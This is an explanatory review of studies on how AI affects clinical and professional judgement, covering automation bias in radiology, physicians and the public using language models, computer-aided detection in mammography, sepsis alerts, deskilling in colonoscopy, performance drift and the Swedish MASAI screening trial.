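Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, considers a reader study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate of the size of this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion. They were given suggestions they believed came from a new AI, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

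| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These effects are very large, but they come from comparing right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how many mammograms the radiologists would have misrated without any suggestion. The researchers also chose the 30% error rate and the run of correct answers that came before the errors. Radiologists might learn to be more careful with a real product that was wrong so often.

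In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans with and without an AI's marks. Some marks were false alarms on harmless variations in the vessels. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false alarms as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Each group had very few readers, so the result for the most experienced could easily change with other people.

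Experience therefore seems to protect readers from wrong advice, even though Yu and colleagues found that it doesn't predict who gains from AI overall. Both can be true because an experienced radiologist who resists bad advice may also resist good advice, and get the same average benefit as a novice who accepts everything.

### Physicians with language models

Early experiments with language models also found that physicians made little use of good advice. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues, a different team from the one in Singapore, randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work through written cases either with GPT-4 and their usual resources or with their usual resources alone. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

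That result is now mainly of historical interest, and more recent experiments have found larger gains. In the randomised rheumatology trial of 2026, medical students with a language model ranked the right diagnosis first more than twice as often as students without one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 exam-style questions, then saw the answer from CORA, an assistant based on the open model Llama 4 Scout that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians could then change their answers, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

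The published counts make it possible to work out what happened when the physician and CORA agreed or disagreed.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| All | | 736 | 608 |

CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), more than the physicians were with its help. Someone who always recognised which of the two was right would have reached 94%. The physicians fell short of that mainly because they rejected CORA's correct answer in 61 decisions. In another 17, they gave up their own correct answer for a wrong one.

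The study had no control group, and every physician answered alone first, so some of the gain could have come from reconsidering the question. The last row suggests that reconsidering contributed little. If it had corrected many answers, it should have corrected a few of those 44 as well, although CORA's wrong answers may have discouraged the physicians from reconsidering.

Before giving a final answer, the physicians judged whether CORA's citations supported its output. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34% if they didn't. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought no citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did.

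Relying on the citations was reasonable, since CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most physicians saw support for its answer and on 66% of the others. That makes the problem hard to fix with a warning, because a physician who ignored the citations would also reject more good advice. It is also unclear how much the citations themselves changed physicians' minds, as a physician who already leans towards CORA's answer may read its sources more generously. Randomly varying which citations physicians see would settle this.

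Physicians also accept bad advice outside the laboratory. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study at 16 Kenyan clinics in which clinicians fully or partly followed a model's harmful recommendations in 59% of the cases where it made them, though follow-up confirmed no harm to patients.

### Where the public loses information

In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, members of the public who discussed medical scenarios with a language model did far worse than the models did alone. The researchers collected 600 responses from the control group and 600 for each of three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. The transcripts show roughly where the correct answers were lost.

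| Stage | Responses with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model receives the full scenario | 94.9% |
| The model mentions a condition while talking to the participant | 66–73%, depending on the model |
| The participant names a condition in the final answer | Under 34.5% |

Incomplete questions explain part of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added more later. The models also responded inconsistently. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

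The second loss occurred when people chose among the model's suggestions. On average, a model mentioned 2.21 conditions in a conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, of which 39% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

Accuracy had less room to fall when people used the models to decide what to do, because the models were not very good at this themselves. Given the full scenario, the models chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. Participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. The control group's odds of naming conditions correctly were 1.76 times those of participants using a model.

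Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. The models' scores on MedQA questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model acting as a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios. When choosing the level of care, they were nearly always either right in all ten attempts at a scenario or wrong in all ten, while real people's results varied much more.

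Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with real people and the models of late 2026, so it is not known whether the whole gap has narrowed. The evidence on the first loss is better. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to describe their own symptoms to one of five agents based on Google's Gemini. One agent let the user lead the conversation, and the other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. A response counted as accurate if its list of up to five diagnoses included the one the user had received from a clinician. The four interviewing agents were on average about 28% more accurate than the agent that let the user lead. Agents that chose their own questions did about as well as those that asked the standard questions doctors learn.

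Having the AI conduct the interview therefore seems to fix much of the first loss. SymptomAI's lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, though the clinicians could not ask their own questions. But Breda and colleagues scored the AI's lists, not what users concluded from them. A user given a list of five possibilities still faces the kind of choice that participants in the earlier experiment made badly.

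Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 17 scenarios. The models did better with messages written the way patients write than in an exam format that made them pick a letter and didn't let them ask questions. An earlier evaluation in the exam format had reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. The newer result is a good reason to doubt that this figure holds in ordinary use. But no real patients wrote the messages or acted on the replies, so the newer study didn't test how users affect the outcome.

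### Developers and law students

In 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers. They completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time.

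The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025 and to people working on code they already knew very well. The developers' misjudgement may persist with newer tools. They had used AI on about half of their own tasks and still got the direction of its effect wrong. Surveys in which professionals estimate how much time AI saves them are therefore weak evidence that it saves any time.

METR started a larger experiment in August 2025 and reported problems with it in February 2026. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, the saving was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. But between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The tasks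 that remained were probably the ones where AI helped least, so the true saving is likely to be larger.

The same difficulty could affect reader studies. An unaided control arm needs experts who are willing to work without AI and still used to doing so. Once most experts rely on AI, those who volunteer for the control arm will be unusual, and comparing two AI systems may be more practical than comparing AI with no AI.

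In a 2025 experiment, Schwarcz and colleagues gave 127 law students six assignments, such as drafting a persuasive letter or analysing a complaint. They randomly assigned students to do each task with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or without AI. AI raised productivity significantly in five of the six assignments, by 34% to 140%. Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also some invented material. Those using Vincent AI, which retrieves real legal sources, made about as many such errors as students without AI.

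These gains are much larger than the radiologists', perhaps because a draft letter is easier to check than a probability. A student can read the draft, keep the good parts and repair the rest, whereas a radiologist given a probability of 40% can check it only against the X-ray. People may benefit more from AI when checking its work is easier than doing the work themselves, although the invented material shows that they don't always check.

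### When the AI does better alone

If the AI does better alone than with a person, the person may be making the decisions worse. Taking people out of some decisions could then work better than training them to use the AI. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar favour dividing the work between radiologists and AI rather than having both do similar tasks.

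In the chest X-ray experiment, Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's estimate to calculate the best way to handle each patient, weighing diagnostic quality against the cost of a radiologist's time. For most patients, the best choice was either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. Many more patients would have gone to a radiologist with AI if the radiologists had correctly combined the AI's estimate with their own information. The case for separating radiologists from AI therefore depends on a human error that better training or a better display might reduce.

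In dermatology, CORA was right in 67 decisions where the physicians' final answer was wrong, and wrong in 31 where their final answer was right. Letting CORA decide alone would therefore have added a net 36 correct answers in 736 decisions. That would be a bad trade, however, if the 31 included the melanomas and the 67 were mostly rashes. The questions also came from public benchmarks, so CORA's underlying model may have been trained on some of them.

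The argument is weaker for the public, because no patient at home has the complete description that the models needed to reach 94.9%. The closest measure of the AI acting alone in that experiment is how often it mentioned a relevant condition. It did so in 66–73% of conversations, usually alongside wrong suggestions.

Evidence for letting an AI act alone would have to start with a study comparing its decisions with those of the people it would replace, working as they do now, whether or not they use AI. The cases should be consecutive and come with the information the AI would have in practice. The reference standard should include something neither the AI nor the people could see, such as a biopsy or a later diagnosis.

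Researchers would also need to count dangerous errors separately, which takes many cases. If an AI makes none in n independent cases, the upper 95% limit on its true rate of dangerous errors is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 cases with no such errors. The 736 decisions in the dermatology study could not have shown this even if CORA had answered every question correctly.

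If an AI will handle only some of the cases, the developer has to fix the rule for selecting them beforehand, and researchers have to test people on the rest. An AI that clears X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence leaves radiologists with fewer patients, a higher proportion of whom are sick and a higher proportion of whom are difficult to diagnose. Because radiologists' recall decisions depend on how common disease is, their accuracy on the old mix of cases would be a poor guide to their accuracy on the new one.

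## Studies of AI in routine use

In an experiment, researchers control which cases people see and when the AI's output appears, but in routine use radiologists decide how much attention to pay to it. The longest record of routine use comes from computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography, software from the 1990s that marks suspicious spots on an image for a radiologist to check.

### Computer-aided detection before and after approval

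The FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998, after promising studies on test sets. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015), the early studies took place in laboratories and measured how many cancers the software marked on selected mammograms. This measure, called standalone sensitivity, does not include what a radiologist does with the marks.

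In 2001, US radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD cost more than $400 million a year.

In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of CAD in routine use that followed 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities started using CAD during the study. Lehman and colleagues later compared digital mammograms read with and without CAD, using records from 323,973 women at 66 facilities. They reported recalls but not biopsies.

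| Measure | Fenton: before CAD | Fenton: after CAD | Lehman: without CAD | Lehman: with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women recalled, per 100 mammograms | 10.1 | 13.2 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Biopsies, per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 | – | – |
| Cancers detected, per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

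At the seven facilities in Fenton's study, biopsies rose by a fifth while cancer detection hardly changed. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) estimates that there were 156 false recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies for each additional cancer detected. Fenton's team repeated the analysis in 2011 with 90 centres and found much less harm. NEJM Clinician reports that specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4% and sensitivity did not change. By 2015, the main comparison no longer showed harm, but it still showed no benefit.

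### Why the marks did not help

CAD seems to have made radiologists more willing to recall women but no better at telling which ones had cancer. There were already hints of this in a laboratory study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, in which 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 from women whose cancers were discovered after a mammogram had been read as negative. With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2%, but they also recalled healthy women in 23.9% of readings, up from 16.9%.

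If radiologists' suspicion is normally distributed among both healthy and diseased women, these figures put the two groups 0.50 standard deviations apart without CAD and 0.51 with it, so the radiologists had moved along the same ROC curve. The same calculation for Fenton's seven facilities gives 2.15 before CAD and 2.13 after. The calculation is rough because it pools many readers, but it suggests that a lower recall threshold can explain nearly all of the change in both studies.

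False marks are a likely reason for the lower threshold. In the laboratory study, the software made 340 marks and found 16 of the 31 cancers, which is about 21 marks per cancer found. In a screening service with 5 cancers per 1,000 women, the same software would make about 1,100 marks for each cancer it found. The true figure would probably be lower, because the study's cancers were unusually hard to see, but a radiologist would still have to dismiss hundreds of marks for every useful one.

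Radiologists may also have used CAD in a way its designers did not intend. Carl D'Orsi, one of Fenton's co-authors, said in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (Ridley, 2007) that a radiologist should read the whole mammogram before looking at the marks, and should never drop a suspicion because the software had not marked it. Lehman and colleagues cite a reader study in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had left it unmarked.

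Lehman and colleagues' own data are consistent with this. Among 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. They advise caution about this subgroup result. These radiologists typically used CAD for more than 90% of their mammograms, so the few they read without it may have been unusual. Neither study recorded whether radiologists looked at the image or the marks first.

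Not all later reader studies were misleading. Lehman and colleagues describe a large one with digital mammograms that found no effect of CAD on radiologists' interpretations, which matches their own results from practice. The early evidence was misleading mainly because it measured the software instead of the radiologists using it.

### Objections to the CAD studies

The 2007 study did not assign women or facilities to CAD at random, and defenders of CAD made several objections to it. Ridley quotes critics who pointed out that radiologists at the CAD facilities had less experience, and that women at the other facilities were older and had denser breasts. This is a good objection to one of the study's main results, an AUC of 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without, which came from comparing all 43 facilities. It applies less to the rise in recalls and biopsies, because that comparison used the same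 seven facilities before and after they adopted CAD, and their patients and radiologists changed little.

Critics also argued that the radiologists were still learning to use CAD. Fenton replied that the facilities had used it for an average of 18 months, that leaving out the first three months made no substantive difference, and that the effects did not fade over time. Lehman and colleagues left out each radiologist's first year with CAD and also found no difference.

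The argument about early cancers is harder to settle. After the seven facilities adopted CAD, detection of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms, though the increase could have been due to chance. One critic told Ridley that most such cancers would become invasive. Fenton answered that many might grow too slowly to cause harm. Neither study followed women long enough to show who was right.

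The larger study also rules out more than Fenton's. Only 156 women with cancer had a mammogram read with CAD in Fenton's study, so its results can't rule out either a substantial rise in sensitivity or a fall. The larger study had 2,520 such women, and its 95% confidence interval for the odds of detecting a cancer ran from 16% lower with CAD to 15% higher. That excludes the 20% improvement that CAD's strongest supporters expected, but not a 10% improvement.

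Other evidence was more favourable. Yee's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports on a 2008 study that found that CAD increased sensitivity with only a small rise in recalls. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a randomised English trial, compared one reader using CAD with two readers. It therefore did not test whether CAD helps a radiologist who works alone, as most in the United States do.

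In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Fenton proposes withholding broad investment in a new technology until large studies have shown that it works in practice. But such studies aren't possible until the technology is widely used. Paying for it at a limited number of sites that record their results would be a reasonable compromise.

### Sepsis alerts and retinal photographs

Two later systems did well on stored data but had problems in hospitals and clinics. The first was a model from Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had already installed it when University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic's own figure.

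MedCity News (2021) wrongly described the model's AUC of 0.63 as the share of patients it classified correctly. The alert figures are easier to interpret. The model raised an alert for nearly a fifth of all patients, yet it identified only 7% of the patients with sepsis whom clinicians had missed.

Much of the gap with Epic's figure came from the reference standard. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise and don't reflect what matters to patients. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 in outside tests of this first version.

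The Michigan researchers also worked from hospital records, so stored data were enough to reveal the low AUC, given local patients and a better definition. Any hospital could have run that test before turning on the alerts. But stored records can't show whether nurses will keep reading alerts after most of the earlier ones were false.

The second system was Google's AI for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Thailand had an obvious use for it, with about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, according to Fudzilla. The AI had done well on Thai data. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared it with human graders on 25,326 "gradable" images (those clear enough to judge) from the national screening programme.

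For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) then observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. They found that conditions in the clinics affected the AI's performance and the nurses' work. A test with only gradable images could not have shown how many photographs a busy clinic would have to retake, or what would happen to patients whose eyes the AI couldn't assess.

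The AI seems to have remained accurate on images it could grade. When it was used live in Thai screening between 2018 and 2020, with specialists checking every image, its accuracy for sight-threatening retinopathy was 94.7%. But the programme referred 31.5% of patients, for reasons that included ungradable images and poor eyesight as well as disease. A clinic needs to plan for all of these referrals, and the accuracy figure covers only some of them.

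### Breast screening in Germany

More recent AI has done better in routine use than CAD did. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and a woman was in the AI group if at least one of them used the AI's viewing software.

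The AI applies a "normal" tag to examinations it rates as clearly unsuspicious, which made up 56.7% of examinations in PRAIM. It also provides a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rates as most suspicious. If the radiologist judges one of these to be normal, the software shows an alert and the suspicious region, and prompts the radiologist to reconsider.

Radiologists chose which viewer to use for each examination, and they could already see the "normal" tags in their list of cases. Some used the AI viewer for the tagged cases and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a zoom function they wanted for difficult images.

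This can distort a comparison. Suppose an AI has no effect on what radiologists find. Of 10,000 women, it tags 6,000 as normal, and 2 of these have cancer. The other 4,000 include 60 with cancer. Radiologists use the AI viewer for all the tagged cases and half of the others, and they find every cancer. The AI group has 32 cancers among 8,000 women, or 4 per 1,000, and the control group has 30 among 2,000, or 15 per 1,000. The AI would appear to reduce the cancer detection rate by almost three-quarters.

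The actual imbalance was smaller. The AI tagged 59.4% of women in the AI group and 53.3% in the control group as normal, but Eisemann and colleagues still had to change their analysis plan. They estimated how likely each woman was to be in the AI group, given her pair of radiologists and whether the AI had tagged her as normal. They gave most weight to women who could easily have been in either group.

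| Per 1,000 women | AI, unadjusted | Control, unadjusted | AI, adjusted | Control, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Detection was higher in the AI group with or without the adjustment, and the adjusted gain was 17.6%, with an interval from 5.7% to 30.8%. The result for recalls is less robust, because the AI group had clearly more recalls before the adjustment but slightly fewer after it. Perhaps the radiologists who used the AI most tended to recall more women anyway.

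The adjustment separated tagged from untagged cases, but it may also have missed differences among the untagged cases, which range from mildly to highly suspicious. Of the untagged cases in the AI group, 3.7% were suspicious enough to trigger the safety net, compared with 3.3% in the control group. That difference favours the AI group, although adjusting for the radiologists may have removed some of it. Eisemann and colleagues also ran a placebo analysis, which should have found no effect. Its estimate was close to zero, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so it could not exclude a bias more than half as large as the main result.

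The safety net provides evidence that doesn't depend on comparing the groups. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, although the other radiologist would probably have caught some of these. About one alert in 11 led to a diagnosis, whereas CAD users looked at hundreds of marks for each cancer. The alert also appeared only after the radiologist had made a judgement, as D'Orsi had recommended for CAD.

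The normal tags may have led radiologists to miss a few cancers. Among cases the AI tagged as normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 0.23 in the control group, possibly because they looked less carefully when they saw the tag. These rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and even if the difference is real, it is small compared with the 204 cancers.

One doubt about CAD applies here too, because more than half of the adjusted gain was in DCIS, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, could have been due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom work for the AI's maker, Vara, say it will take two to three years of follow-up to learn whether fewer women develop cancer between screenings. Randomised trials avoid the problem of radiologists choosing their cases, but they need the same follow-up.

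### Do clinicians lose their skill?

Routine use may also change how well people work without the AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI that highlights growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the doctors worked without AI, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% in the three months after.

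Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspects that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI (Rogelberg, 2025). After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower, HMP Global Learning Network reports. But the study covered 1,443 examinations over a short period and had no control group. If doctors reserved the AI for certain kinds of patient, the patients they examined without it would have differed from those they saw before they had it.

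*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a better test, run in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
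| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between the doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither group differed significantly from its starting level once the AI was removed. Without adjustment for differences between patients, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth after the AI was removed were 0.93 times their odds before they had it, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This excludes a loss as large as the Polish study's estimate of 0.69, but that study's interval extended to 0.89, so both results are compatible with a modest loss.

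The AI also made no measurable difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors while they were using it. They may have paid it little attention and so never come to rely on it. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The other inexperienced doctors were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, also calls the evidence reassuring.

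The Polish result looks more like a reason to investigate deskilling than an established effect. If deskilling occurs, it will also distort later evaluations. A study that compares doctors with and without an AI they have used for years could find a large benefit simply because they have become worse at working without it.

### Drift after installation

An AI's performance can drift even if its software stays the same, because patients, equipment and record-keeping change. One AI found more cancers than the first reader on stored mammograms from the English screening service, and later ran on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without affecting anyone's care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the new data differed enough from the old that the AI's threshold needed recalibrating.

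In the earlier example of 100 women, suppose a new X-ray machine raises every woman's suspicion score by two points. The AI still ranks the women in the same order, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would see no change. But a threshold of 5 now recalls every woman who would previously have scored 3 or more, and false alarms rise from 12 to 32 among the 80 healthy women.

Epic has since replaced its sepsis model. Version 2, released in November 2022, is trained on each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This is a large improvement on the earlier model's 0.63, but performance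 still varied widely between institutions, and staff received a great many alerts, most of them false. The researchers recommend that each hospital validate the model locally and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts.

How quickly a hospital notices drift depends on what it measures. Suppose an AI's sensitivity for breast cancer falls from 85% to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, a screening service would need about 900 cancers from before the change and 900 from after. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, that is 150,000 women in each period, and the service would also have to wait for the missed cancers to appear. To detect a rise in the share of women the AI flags, from 6.5% to 8%, it would need only about 4,700 women in each period and no follow-up.

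The flag rate is therefore the better early warning, but it can't show whether the AI or the patients have changed. Running each new version of the software on the same stored images would help to separate the two, because any difference in the scores would come from the software. Updates are frequent enough to make this worthwhile. During the 20 months of PRAIM, Vara updated its product ten times and the underlying AI models three times, so the German results describe the average performance of several versions, and a hospital that buys the product today may get a different one.

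## Prospective and randomised trials

In the German screening study PRAIM, radiologists chose which mammograms to read with the AI, and Eisemann and colleagues had to adjust for those choices afterwards. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the AI at random. Apart from the AI, the two groups then differ only by chance, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

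Even without randomisation, a prospective study has advantages over a reader study. The researchers write their plan first and then run a fixed version of the AI on cases as they arrive, so nobody can pick the cases that suit it. Clinicians know their decisions will affect patients. The outcomes haven't happened yet, so they can't have been in the AI's training data or influenced the choice of cases.

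Prospective randomised trials of language models are still rare. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) cites a review of 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine from January 2022 to September 2025. Of these, 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 were prospective randomised trials.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Sweden's MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of AI in a mammography screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists.

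In the AI group, the Transpara software gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores. Because MASAI tested these changes together, its results can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of sending the riskiest cases to two readers.

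The researchers published results in stages, starting with a safety analysis of 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. False positives were 1.5% in both groups. Radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI because each examination needed just over one reading on average instead of two.

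With all the women included, detection rates were 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, a 29% increase. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. In PRAIM, by contrast, more than half of the additional cancers were DCIS, which may never become dangerous.

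The trial's main endpoint, interval cancer, took longer to assess. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. These cancers are typically more aggressive than those found at screening.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
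| Per 1,000 women (95% interval) | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out a 20% increase in the rate of interval cancers. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported screening passed because the upper end of the interval was just below 1.20.

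Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the same result as "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) calls it a 12% reduction. That reduction is statistically indistinguishable from no change, because the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap of 11 or more cancers about 40% of the time. Even for aggressive subtypes, a gap at least as large as the one observed, 43 against 59, would arise by chance about one time in nine.

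The non-inferiority result is still valuable, because the main danger of fewer readings was that radiologists would miss more cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval, an 18% rise, would mean about one more interval cancer for every 3,000 women. A screening service short of radiologists could reasonably accept that risk in return for the time saved and the additional cancers found.

### What the rise in sensitivity means

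The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but most of it came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from a fall in interval cancers, which are those that came to light in the following two years. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of about 76, while the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

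Some of the other 65 cancers would probably have shown up at the next screening, in which case the AI found them about two years early. Others might never have caused harm. Counting the cancers found at the next round would help distinguish these explanations. If the AI mostly found cancers early, there should be fewer at that round in the AI group than in the control group.

Earlier tests on stored images had suggested a larger effect on interval cancers than MASAI found. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites studies in which Transpara correctly classified about half of these cancers. If radiologists had acted on every correct warning, interval cancers might have fallen by about half, but MASAI's confidence interval excludes a fall of more than 35%.

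A high AI score helps a woman only if a radiologist sees a reason to recall her. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 37 (31%). If the same share applied in Sweden, a true fall of 12% in interval cancers would be more than a third of the fall radiologists could achieve by spotting every visible sign. For most women in the Swedish trial's AI group, one fewer radiologist also read the mammograms, which may have offset some of the software's benefit.

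### Where else the Swedish results apply

A breast radiologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain points out that MASAI covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that its radiologists had moderate to high experience. Their experience matters particularly because a single radiologist read most of the examinations in the AI group, and a novice working alone might miss cancers that a second reader would have caught.

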